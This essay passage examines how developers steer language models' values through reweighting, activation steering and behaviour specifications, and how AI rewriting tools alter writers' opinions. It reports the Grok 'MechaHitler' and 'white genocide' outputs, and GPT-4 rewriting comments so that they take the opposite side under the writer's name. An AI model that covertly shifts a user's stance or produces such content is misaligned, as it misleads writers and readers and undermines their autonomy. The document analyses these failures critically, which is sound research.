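|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 12% | 35% |
| 2 | 2% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1% |

Even 2% can overstate the user's chance of seeing "wrong", and a developer who intends a as a mild preference may in effect ban the word. Many systems choose only among the most probable words, up to a combined probability of perhaps 95%. At a = 2, "debatable" exceeds 95% by itself, so "wrong", which started out equally probable, can no longer appear. A system that always picks the most probable word would exclude "wrong" at any strength above zero.

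Steering typically fails because it is too strong, and the harm is uneven. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of a related method for making GPT-2 less toxic, the model's ability to predict African American English collapsed long before its ability to predict white-aligned English.

The last method works on activations, the numbers that a model calculates at each of its layers as it processes text. The developer runs the model on pairs of contrasting answers, such as one that endorses a statement against gay rights and one that opposes it. It averages the activations for each kind of answer and subtracts one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal space. As the model writes each word, software adds a multiple of v to the activations h at a chosen layer:

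h' = h + a·v

A positive value of a pushes the text toward the first kind of answer, and a negative value pushes it toward the second. If a is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. The text often changes in other ways that nobody requested. The developer needs a set of examples and access to the model's internals, but does not have to retrain the model.

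### What Anthropic and OpenAI steer toward

None of these methods determines which values a developer should choose. Anthropic and OpenAI set out their choices in their behaviour specifications.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues mostly try to cultivate judgment instead of writing rules. They grant that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. But rules fail in unforeseen situations, and Askell and colleagues think a model generalises better from reasons than from unexplained constraints. They also want people across the political spectrum to see Claude as "fair and trustworthy" (quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*). Anthropic states the same aim in an account of how it trains and tests Claude for even-handedness.

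*Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* describes the document as mostly avoiding a stand on specific values, apart from a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to make biological weapons. This understates how much of a stand a company takes when it aims for fairness, because someone has to decide which questions are open enough to deserve a balanced answer. Most people would want a model to give a balanced answer about abortion and would be appalled if it gave one about slavery, and where to draw the line between the two is a moral judgment.

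Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect users' autonomy by treating them as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". They would let Claude change someone's mind with evidence and sound argument, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses.

OpenAI's summary of its first Model Spec, in 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. A model that followed this literally could hardly correct a mistake. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's February 2025 announcement, sets out a less absolute rule, under which the model should not steer users with an agenda and should be objective by default but willing to explore any topic from any perspective. According to thezvi's list of rules from that version, a separate rule forbids helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

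The October 2025 version goes further and makes part of this a company commitment. OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or "for undermining human autonomy". The company also discourages moralising. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide it, and OpenAI counts demanding an ethical justification first as a violation. According to OpenAI's release notes, the August 2026 revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters in moral disputes because a question can assume the disputed claim, as when a user asks why gay parents harm their children.

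OpenAI makes objectivity a default that only an explicit instruction can change. It writes that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes" and that an explicit instruction keeps the change "transparent and legible". This is a good argument when the user gives the instruction, but a firm that builds a product on the model can also give it, in a system message that the user never sees. OpenAI promises not to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. It encourages other firms to follow the same principles but does not require them to. OpenAI trusts that firms with overly restrictive rules will lose customers to competitors, but customers can't leave because of an instruction they don't know about.

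Models also miss these targets fairly often. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the specification 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The tests cover the whole specification, including tone and personality, so a model with a good overall score could still do badly on political questions.

### What happened to Grok

Two incidents in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed how much a few lines of instructions can change a chatbot's replies. The company's chatbot, Grok, replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a post. On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's earnings.

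xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said violated its policies and values. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

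Outsiders could see the next change in the published prompts. In early July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated", and to assume that media viewpoints are biased. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims.

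When the company apologised on July 12, it instead blamed an update to software that feeds the bot, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. The update, it said, had left outdated code active for 16 hours, which made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts. xAI said it had run experiments to find the instructions responsible, and it named three: Grok should not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and should reply like a human and keep things engaging.

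Removing instructions one at a time and checking the result is the right way to find the cause. But xAI ran the tests itself and did not publish the data, so outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed, or whether the publicly added instruction also played a part.

Such short instructions had such wide effects partly because the system prompt precedes every conversation. The change in May reached Grok's replies within hours, whereas biased ratings would have affected them only after a round of training.

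The model also predicts each reply from its entire input, so an instruction about South Africa is still included when the question is about baseball. If the instruction doesn't specify when it applies, or the model doesn't follow that part, the model becomes more likely to bring up South Africa in any conversation.

The July instructions described a kind of speaker rather than a topic. In training text, writers who say they are not afraid to offend the politically correct often go on to express a recognisable set of opinions, some of them hateful. A model that imitates the attitude is likely to reproduce the opinions too. Askell and colleagues think the effects of narrow training spread in a similar way. The instruction to match a post's tone then had its worst effects in threads that were already extremist. This explanation is an inference, but it fits what Grok wrote and xAI's own account.

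The instructions that went wrong in July were meant to make Grok less inhibited, but they replaced one set of imposed values with another. Most people who read Grok's replies had no part in choosing either set.

### Side effects of steering the activations

A developer can calculate a direction from examples, add it to the model's activations and set its strength to a decimal place, which looks more precise than describing a personality in words. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested what else this changes in the text.

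The researchers steered small, openly available models from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) using 8,284 questions, each with two opposing answers. The questions formed eleven sets, each about one attitude or behaviour. One set contained statements against LGBTQ rights, and others concerned physical force, the pursuit of wealth, and whether a model accepts changes to its own goals. For each question, the researchers compared an unsteered answer with answers at eight steering strengths, four in each direction.

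To decide what to measure, the team first had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, list the differences between pairs of answers. A person reduced its 1,028 suggestions to 26 features, and the team kept the 15 on which DeepSeek and a human annotator agreed well enough, including formality, ambiguity and the use of evidence. DeepSeek then scored each answer on every feature from 0 (absent) to 2 (strongly present).

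Across three models, eleven sets and 15 features, steering significantly changed the measured feature in 424 of 495 comparisons (86%). Ambiguity rose in 94% of its comparisons, contradiction in 91% and metaphor in 76%. Claims had less supporting evidence in 49% of comparisons and more in 33%. Some effects depended on the model. For example, reasoning became deeper in Qwen and shallower in Llama and Gemma.

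The shifts in ambiguity and contradiction were consistent as well as statistically significant, averaging about 0.80 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means that every pair that changed moved the same way. Consistency matters here because, with thousands of questions, even a trivial change can be statistically significant. Both features were uncommon in the answers, so most steered answers did not contradict themselves. Developers who judge steered text by its perplexity could miss these shifts, because perplexity correlated only weakly to moderately with the 15 features.

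These side effects matter when the steered text goes out under somebody's name. If a company steers an essay toward tolerance and the essay becomes vaguer and less well supported, readers will blame the writer or think less of the case for tolerance.

Adarsh and colleagues tried to repair the damage with a second direction, u, which they calculated from answers that scored 2 and 0 on the affected feature:

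h' = h + a·v ± b·u

The sign depends on whether steering had removed the feature or introduced it, and b grows with the size of a. This repair restored the original score in 78% of the answers tested, and the model kept its steered preference in about 93%. Removing a feature was easier than restoring it. For depth of reasoning, the repair succeeded in 96% of cases where steering had added it, but in only 63% where steering had removed it. In Qwen, adding formality preserved the steered preference in only 61% of cases.

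The repair isn't ready for a commercial product. The team corrected one feature at a time, and only in answers where that feature had gone from one end of the scale to the other. A developer would first have to find those answers. Of the 484 successful repairs the team read, 74% had no defects and 16% repeated themselves. The scores also depend on a judge whose agreement with the human annotator was only moderate for most features, and the models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems. Still, the steering method is less precise than its formula suggests, because it needs a second push to correct the first.

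### The values a model states and the values it writes

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, May 2026) found that a model's stated values are a poor guide to what it writes. Asking a model what it values is therefore a poor way for a developer to find out whether steering has worked.

The VALDI test uses 4,941 requests for advice about personal, social and ethical dilemmas. The model does three separate tasks for each request. First, it indicates whether good advice would encourage, discourage or be neutral about each of Schwartz's ten values. Second, it answers the person directly. Third, it writes out four steps of reasoning and then answers. Two GPT-4.1 models identify the values in the replies, and the researchers calculate how well these match the values the model stated in the first task. A perfect match would score 1, and random labels score about 0.3.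 The table gives the results for 500 of the dilemmas.

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

All four models did better than chance but fell far short of a match, and reasoning made three of them worse. GPT-4o often brought up stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its reply. It was more likely to keep security and universalism. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that later training favours socially acceptable answers, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

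The scoring probably exaggerates the gap. It counts a value missing from the reply as neutral, so a model loses points if it says achievement deserves encouragement and then doesn't mention achievement in its reply. A few sentences of advice can't promote every relevant value, and a good adviser would leave some out. This has less effect on the comparison between direct replies and replies given after reasoning, because the same rule applies to both.

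In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, followed the specification more often than GPT-5 Instant (89% against 82%). Both results can be right, because OpenAI measured compliance with a document that it trains its models toward, while VALDI asked models to write four steps of reasoning and compared the reply with the models' own stated values. Training a model to reason about particular principles may help where only asking it to reason does not.

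Rakshit and colleagues then built a system, VIVALDI, to close the gap. One version repairs the finished reply in five steps:

1. Identify the values in the reply.
2. Compare them with the values the model stated, and list those that are missing, overdone or contradictory.
3. Turn the list into instructions for a rewrite.
4. Rewrite the reply.
5. Score the new reply, and keep it if it matches at least as well as the best one so far.

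Another version does this to the reasoning and then has the model write a new reply from it. A third version repairs the reasoning, then also repairs the reply if it still doesn't match well enough.

The researchers tested all three on GPT-4o with 500 dilemmas. Repairing finished replies raised the score from 0.451 to 0.539 after one rewrite and 0.577 after two. Repairing only the reasoning barely changed the score, which went from 0.432 to 0.431 after one rewrite and 0.444 after two. The combined version reached 0.533 with one rewrite and 0.521 with two.

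The same kind of judge chose the rewrites and gave the final scores, so some of the gain may come from wording that suits the judge. Rakshit and colleagues therefore also showed people unlabeled pairs of replies to 60 dilemmas and asked which reply better matched the stated values. Excluding ties, people preferred the repaired finished replies to the direct ones 65% to 68% of the time. Compared with replies written after unrepaired reasoning, they preferred the version with repaired reasoning 57% to 60% of the time and the combined version 71% to 72% of the time.

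The highest figure doesn't make the combined version the best, because it was competing with weaker replies than the version that repaired only finished text. But the reasoning-only and combined versions faced the same opponent, and people favoured the one that could also rewrite the reply. Their choices support the main finding, that a developer who wants particular values in a text should check the text itself. (Reranking follows the same logic, but chooses among finished texts without rewriting them.)

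VIVALDI targeted whatever values the model had stated for that dilemma. A company could substitute its own list, and the five steps would work the same way. They would also work on an email a user had written, but the "missing" values would then be ones the user never meant to express.

### Less restrictive, or only less visible

Steering is milder than filtering in one respect. A filter can delete a sentence, while steering only makes words less likely, because softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero. But software that discards unlikely words can still rule a word out entirely. Even if the word remains possible, a model that produces it once in fifty attempts is little help to a writer who needs it now.

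It matters more whether the user can undo the steering. If an explicit instruction overrides a default, someone who wants a one-sided case against same-sex marriage can get it by asking. That is less restrictive than a filter, which blocks the text however the user asks. Reweighting and activation steering can't be overridden this way, because they affect every word regardless of the request. Training may or may not allow it. A developer can train a model to prefer balance and to drop it on request, but only testing will show whether the model learned to drop it.

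A defender of steering could answer that even a model whose steering is hard to override gives the user some text to work with, while a filter gives none. This is a good reply when the system is answering in its own voice. A company has to choose some manner of speaking for its assistant, and choosing a gentle one doesn't stop anyone else from being harsh. Grok's July posts show that the alternative can be much worse.

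In writing assistance, steering that the writer can't switch off is harder to notice than a filter on suggestions, and it can interfere more with what the writer says. If a filter blocks a suggestion that ends in "wrong", the writer finishes the sentence and says what they meant. If steering changes the ending to "debatable", the writer gets a fluent sentence that makes a different judgment, and the autocomplete experiments suggest that few writers would notice the bias.

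The choice of steering method affects people who speak through a communication device. If a system prompt makes the device polite, the maker can add a line for a user who likes to swear. If the politeness comes from steering the model's activations in a particular direction, every suggested sentence may be mild, whatever the user's instructions, and nothing on the screen will show that the model could have written a ruder one.

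## Changing values while rewriting a person's text

When someone asks a system to improve a comment they have written, researchers can compare the two versions to see what the system changed. They can also ask the writer whether the changes were welcome and ask readers how they judge each version. Researchers have found in experiments that rewriting often alters the values in a text, and sometimes the side it takes, even when the system is told to preserve the meaning.

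### Making comments constructive

Shahid and colleagues ran an experiment with 347 people in India and the United States. First, 116 of them each wrote a constructive comment on a Reddit thread, either "Those who oppose same-sex marriage, why?" or "Why do people dislike Islam?" The researchers then had GPT-4 rewrite each comment to make it constructive, in at most 100 words. Drawing on participants' own descriptions, they defined "constructive" as respectful, fact-based, balanced and thoughtful. They also told GPT-4 the writer's country and side of the debate. Another 51 people wrote two comments each and chose their own instructions for the rewrite, bringing the total to 218 pairs of original and rewritten comments.

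The table gives each value's share of all the passages that the team labelled with one of Schwartz's ten values.

| Comments | Value | People's versions | GPT-4's versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Security | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| All | Conformity | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| All | Benevolence | 9.6% | 18.8% |
| All | Universalism | 33.3% | 44.6% |
| By opponents of same-sex marriage | Tradition | 27.4% | 8.0% |
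| By opponents of same-sex marriage | Universalism | 19.5% | 47.3% |

Comments by supporters of same-sex marriage or Islam already appealed to equality and tolerance, and GPT-4 did not significantly change the values in them. It changed opponents' comments so much that universalism had a slightly larger share in their rewritten comments than in the rewritten comments overall. The team read the opponents' comments and found that 89% of the changes in values came with a change in stance, towards neutrality or support.

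The Indian participant who feared for his country's "heritages", for example, also argued that marriage is meant for having children. GPT-4 rewrote his comment to open by denying this and to point out that many heterosexual couples cannot have children or choose not to. In effect, it wrote a reply to him and put it under his name, although its instructions specified which side he was on.

GPT-4's comments were also longer and more polite. Their average score on the SMOG index, a formula that estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, rose from 7.4 to 15.3. (Shahid and colleagues call this more readable, but a higher score means a harder text.)

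The researchers then showed pairs of comments to 180 other people without saying who wrote which. Each person read comments by people from their own country who shared their stance, and picked the version closer to their own values.

| Readers | Chose GPT-4's version, United States | Chose GPT-4's version, India |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose same-sex marriage | 43.1% | 47.5% |
| Support same-sex marriage | 68.4% | 67.5% |
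| Oppose Islam | 47% | no significant preference |
| Support Islam | 75% | 68.3% |

Opponents liked the rewritten comments less than supporters did, but they did not strongly reject them. In three of the four groups of opponents, a small majority chose the human version. Some may have liked the milder wording. One Indian opponent of Islam, for instance, did not think it right to generalise about a whole community. Opponents were also judging other people's comments, and might have minded more if GPT-4 had reversed their own.

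Only about ten of the 58 participants who first wrote about same-sex marriage opposed it, so the evidence on opponents is limited. The experiment also covered just two topics, in English, and used a model that OpenAI has long since replaced.

### Told to keep the meaning

GPT-4's instructions asked for balance and did not ask it to preserve the writer's position, so it arguably did roughly what it was told. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models from five families to improve the writing in people's Twitter posts while preserving the voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The team left out rewritten posts that had switched sides, reasoning that few users would publish them.

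Gemma 3, an openly available Google model, still made the remaining posts more favourable on every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the shift is probably a general tendency to sound positive. But some of it looks political. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, the models tended to push texts towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from the death penalty.

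The opinions models gave when asked directly predicted the direction of their edits only moderately well (a correlation of 0.41). The models expressed a favourable view of atheism but edited posts to be less favourable to it.

The argument that default suggestions do harm needs a lean that is much the same for every user, and these edits come closer to showing one than the autocomplete experiments did. Tsirtsis and colleagues also worked out how such a lean could add up. In their model, people repeatedly update their opinions after reading each other's posts:

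new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read

Here λ is a person's stubbornness, from 0 to 1. Suppose an AI system rewrites every post and moves the opinion in it a fraction (1 − m) of the way towards a position of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is spread evenly through the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of rewriting, multiplied by

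(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

If each rewrite moves a post a tenth of the way, the final shift is 2.9 times the one-off shift for people with a stubbornness of 0.2. At a stubbornness of 0.5 it is 0.9 times, so the network slightly dampens the shift. The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom had Gemma 3 edit everything they posted. With the most responsive population they tried, the final shift on abortion was 8.9 times the one-off shift.

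That figure comes from a calculation, and nobody has observed an effect like it. The calculation assumes that people take a post's apparent opinion at face value and that those who adopt the tool use it every time. LinkedIn discontinued the best-known example, its tool for improving posts, after more than two years.

An even narrower instruction is to correct only the grammar. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using essays about self-driving cars that 86 students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. One student concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the reason no longer supports. It also removed the student's "perhaps".

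The researchers had also given the models an expert's comments on each essay. The models changed the essays more without these comments, even though some comments asked for better claims or evidence, which may have led a model to do more than correct the grammar.

### What readers conclude about the writer

None of these measurements reveals what a reader would think of the person behind the text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked readers directly. In the first of their five studies, 1,501 adults in the UK gave their views on three political proposals each, drawn from a balanced list of 100. For each proposal, a writer did the following:

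1. Rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
2. Received a paragraph from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, which had seen only the rating, only the reasons or only the writer's paragraph.
3. Edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.
4. Chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

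Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were small. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time and preferred their own 16%. They had already written their own paragraphs, so laziness can't explain the choice. Just over half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people, who did not know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes. The AI-assisted versions, including the writers' edits, differed from the human ones on every attribute. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales. They also seemed more optimistic and less angry, and readers were more likely to take them for well-paid, highly educated native speakers of English.

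Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that AI-assisted paragraphs made those impressions less accurate. This counts against the idea that the AI's version might be more accurate because many people understate their opinions when they write.

The writers also said how acceptable they would find each kind of change, from 0 to 100.

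| With AI, the writing or writer seems | Change in readers' ratings | Writers' acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how their opinions, emotions or background came across, but AI changed all of these. The three models did so to almost the same degree. Giving a model more of the writer's own text reduced these changes but did not prevent them. The average change across the 20 attributes with 100-point scales was 10.5 points when the model was given only a rating, and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph.

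### More extreme, more neutral, more alike

These results seem to contradict a different experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which AI made people's writing more neutral. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Among those who had the model write much of the essay, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. But participants chose how much to use the model, and those who used it heavily may already have cared less about the question.

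The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Röttger and colleagues always gave the models a rating, reasons or a paragraph that showed the writer's position, and the models then argued for that position well. Someone who types in only the essay question gives the model no side to argue, and a commercial assistant will usually present both sides. Shahid and colleagues asked for balance and got it, mostly to one side's disadvantage.

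A calm tone can also hide a firm stance. "The government should close every coal plant this year", for example, is an extreme position stated without anger. In *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, Llama 3.1 tended to make the tone of texts more neutral. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study likewise came across as less angry when they used AI, but also as more extreme.

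The experiments agree more closely on homogenisation, the narrowing of differences between people's texts. AI-assisted writers seemed more alike than unassisted ones on 22 of Röttger and colleagues' 29 attributes, partly because AI changed the weakest writing most. Writers whose own paragraphs were among the least confident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained fewer than three, so readers lost a way of telling tentative opinions from firm ones.

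Homogenisation of style is even better documented. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed over 880,000 texts and found that rewriting by language models reduced variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50% but preserved the core content. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that rewritten personal stories used the first person less and moved from events towards abstract reflection. Preserving a story's content does not guarantee that its values survive, because a rewrite can keep all the facts and still lose the teller's attitude to them.

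### Choosing the version closest to the writer

In their third study, Röttger and colleagues tried to stop AI from making people seem more extreme. Each of 769 new writers received one ordinary AI paragraph, one from a model with extra instructions, and one selected by reranking. The models saw only the writer's list of reasons, because the effect had been strongest in that condition.

The 113 words of extra instructions described the problem, said that most writers disliked it, and told the model not to distort the writer's stance. Readers rated the paragraphs the model wrote without these instructions 7.4 points more extreme than the writers' own, and those it wrote with them 6.2 points more extreme. The 1.2-point difference could easily be chance.

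Reranking worked better. It used two reward models, both versions of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on readers' ratings from the first study:

1. The AI model writes ten candidate paragraphs from the writer's reasons.
2. The first reward model predicts what stance readers would see in each candidate, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour).
3. The second reads only the writer's reasons and predicts what stance readers would see in a paragraph the writer had written unaided.
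4. A program measures how far each predicted stance is from the midpoint, 50, and subtracts the writer's distance from each candidate's. A positive result means that the candidate is more extreme than the writer.
5. It multiplies the size of the difference by 0.688 if the candidate is more extreme and by 0.448 if it is more moderate, then delivers the candidate with the lowest result.

The two weights reflect how many writers in the first study objected to each kind of change. About 69% did not want to seem more extreme, and about 45% did not want to seem more moderate.

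In an invented example, a writer mildly supports a 20 mph speed limit in towns, and the second reward model predicts a stance of 68, 18 points above the midpoint. Candidate rewrite A calls the limit long overdue, B argues for it plainly, and C supports it but raises a concern about slower buses.

| Candidate | Predicted stance | Distance from 50 | Difference from the writer | Weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
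| A | 85 | 35 | +17 | 0.688 | 11.7 |
| B | 74 | 24 | +6 | 0.688 | 4.1 |
| C | 60 | 10 | −8 | 0.448 | 3.6 |

The writer gets C. B is closer in plain points, but the weights count its exaggeration more heavily than C's understatement.

The choice can be wrong if the prediction of the writer's stance is wrong, and these predictions were off by 9.3 points on average. If readers would have placed this writer at 77, B would have been the right choice. Such errors partly cancel out over many writers but can still lead to the wrong choice for a single writer.

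Another weakness of the formula is that it measures only the distance from the midpoint. A paragraph against the speed limit with a predicted stance of 32 is also 18 points from 50, so it would get a perfect score of zero. This is unlikely to matter when the model has a clear list of reasons to work from, but it would matter a great deal for the constructive comments, where GPT-4 sometimes changed sides.

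In the experiment, reranking cut the distortion by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers strictly preferred the reranked paragraph to their own 48.8% of the time, compared with 58.9% for ordinary AI paragraphs.

This is probably because reranking also removed changes the writers wanted. It reduced the boost to apparent confidence and clarity by about 27% each, and to apparent knowledge by about 17%. Readers who saw a writer as more extreme also tended to see the writer as more confident (a correlation of 0.60), and the more closely an attribute correlated with extremity, the more reranking reduced its boost.

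Changing "I think a lower limit would probably save lives" to "A lower limit will save lives" removes the hedges, which can make the writer sound both more certain and more extreme. A program that picks the less extreme paragraph will therefore tend to pick the one that kept the hedges. A writer who is quite certain of a moderate view, such as that some roads should have the lower limit and others should not, needs a paragraph that is both firm and moderate, but scoring paragraphs only on stance does not select for firmness.

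Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to make assistants less distortive unless someone resolves this trade-off. That seems right for a company that trains its models on users' ratings, since rewarding confidence would also make the models' rewrites somewhat more extreme.

### Trust and persuasion

The changes matter more if they affect what readers do. In the fourth study, 802 new readers played a game with real money. They read a paragraph, received 20p, and decided how much to hand to its author. The researchers told them the author would get three times that amount and could return some of it, though the researchers had actually fixed the returns in advance. Readers handed over 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The gap was 0.58p when AI had changed readers' impressions of the author only a little, and 2.49p when it had changed them a lot.

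The fifth study measured persuasion. Nearly 8,000 people rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further than human ones. The advantage again depended on the size of the distortion, reaching 2.87 points where the distortion was large and not being significant where it was small.

Röttger and colleagues conclude from this that the effects come specifically from distortive AI. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because they sorted existing pairs of paragraphs by the amount of distortion and did not vary it themselves. AI changes weak writing most, so many of the heavily distorted pairs probably had a poor human paragraph, and almost any competent rewrite would be more persuasive. They also measured distortion as an average over 20 attributes, including clarity and informativeness,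 so some of the extra persuasion may come from better explanation, which is not harmful.

The extra trust is more worrying. Polishing a paragraph does nothing to make its author more likely to return the money.

### Faithful or civil

Platforms including Bluesky, Messenger and LinkedIn have used language models to help people rewrite messages or reduce toxic content. Shahid and colleagues describe a dilemma between protecting vulnerable groups and accommodating a wider range of values, including some that conflict with that protection. The case for civility is strongest in threads like those in their study, where gay and Muslim readers would otherwise read one hostile comment after another. They also cite earlier research that found conversations improved when a model helped people be polite and acknowledge the other side.

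But that kind of help doesn't have to change the writer's position. The Indian participant's comment could have become: "I don't think India should legalise same-sex marriage. To me, marriage is about having children, and changing it would also change a tradition that many of us value." This version is respectful, and he would recognise it as his own. Gay readers may still find it painful, because the opinion itself hurts, and no rewording can prevent that without removing the opinion.

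Faithful rewriting also serves readers. People use comments to judge what others believe and whom they need to persuade. If a tool makes opponents' comments read as support, readers will think a dispute is closer to settled than it is, and nobody will answer the objections people actually hold. The tool also serves opponents worse, since it left supporters' positions alone.

When the user has asked only for a change of tone, I think the system should preserve the stance and the reasons for it, and make only the manner more civil. Some cases remain hard. An American participant claimed that the government promotes gay marriage as part of a plan to reduce the population, and GPT-4 replaced this with a sentence about love and commitment. A faithful and courteous version would make a conspiracy theory more presentable, which is also a poor result. In such cases the system would do better to question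 the claim, or to decline and say why. The writer can still post the original, so readers can see what he thinks.

### Whether accepting a draft is consent

A company could again answer that the writer is free to edit the text. People have long let editors and colleagues improve their words, and a writer may well find that someone else has put their opinion better than they did. Most of the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study seem to have felt this way.

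Writers also said they did not want to seem more extreme, then approved paragraphs that made them seem so. These responses can be consistent, because the survey asked about each change separately while the draft combined several, and a writer could reasonably accept some exaggeration in exchange for a clearer paragraph. The lower preference for reranked text fits this explanation, as does the finding that warning writers about the distortions beforehand changed neither how often they edited nor which version they preferred.

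Such a trade counts as consent, however, only if the writer knows what they are giving up. A writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate without noticing that it has done so in a particular paragraph. The exaggeration lies in how strangers read the text, which is hard for writers to judge because they already know what they meant.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with autocomplete. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with an assistant biased for or against social media, and replayed each person's session to them. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, but they had not noticed how far the suggestions had set the direction of their writing. Writers' satisfaction is not a reliable sign of whether AI has changed their writing either. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, heavy users of AI said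 their essays sounded less like them, but were about as satisfied as people who had written alone.

The stakes probably matter too. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study were paid to give opinions on proposals the researchers had picked, and nobody they knew would read the result. People writing to an employer or an estranged brother might change far more than 23% of drafts.

A writer who accepts a draft permits the company's spelling corrections and its tidying of the argument, but this is weak evidence that they agreed to a new reason or a stronger verdict. A company that wanted real agreement could show new reasons and stronger verdicts separately, as a word processor marks an editor's corrections, and keep the writer's sentence until they approve the new one.

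## Telling people about the values in a text

Disclosure tells people about the values in an AI system's text without removing suggestions or rewriting sentences, much as a word processor marks an editor's changes without altering the text further. It therefore seems to avoid restricting speech while ending influence that people don't know about. Whether it does either depends on who gets the information and what it contains.

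Suppose again that an assistant helps someone write about same-sex marriage. The company could make four kinds of disclosure.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the writer | The person using the assistant | "Suggestions on this topic tend to favour one side" | The writer discounts the suggestions or edits them |
| Origin label | The reader | "AI-generated" | The reader knows a machine wrote the text and can weigh it accordingly |
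| Rule notice | The user who gets an answer | "The operator has told this assistant to present both sides" | The user knows why the answer looks as it does, and can ask differently or go elsewhere |
| Published rules | Anyone | A behaviour specification or system prompt | Researchers, buyers and critics can compare the company's promises with the model's behaviour |

### Warning the writer

Writers may approve AI paragraphs that exaggerate their views because they don't know that AI does this. Röttger and colleagues ran a second study to test whether a warning would help.

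They recruited 669 new writers, who followed the same procedure as in the first study. About three-quarters of them saw a pop-up, which they had to acknowledge before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. It came in three versions:

- 154 writers read about the two changes that writers had liked least, which were seeming more extreme and seeming less open to changing their minds.
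- 160 writers read about the two they had liked most, which were clearer and more relevant writing.
- 185 writers read about all four.

Writers who saw no pop-up edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. None of the three pop-ups reliably changed either figure, not even the second, which was close to an advertisement for the assistant.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain the writers' choices, and that interventions aimed at users cannot stop the unwelcome changes from spreading. The second conclusion goes too far, because the study could have missed a change of around five percentage points. Each writer dealt with three proposals, so each group produced only about 500 AI paragraphs. The pop-up also described what AI tends to do without indicating whether it had done so in the paragraph on the screen, so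 writers who believed the warning still had to find any exaggeration themselves.

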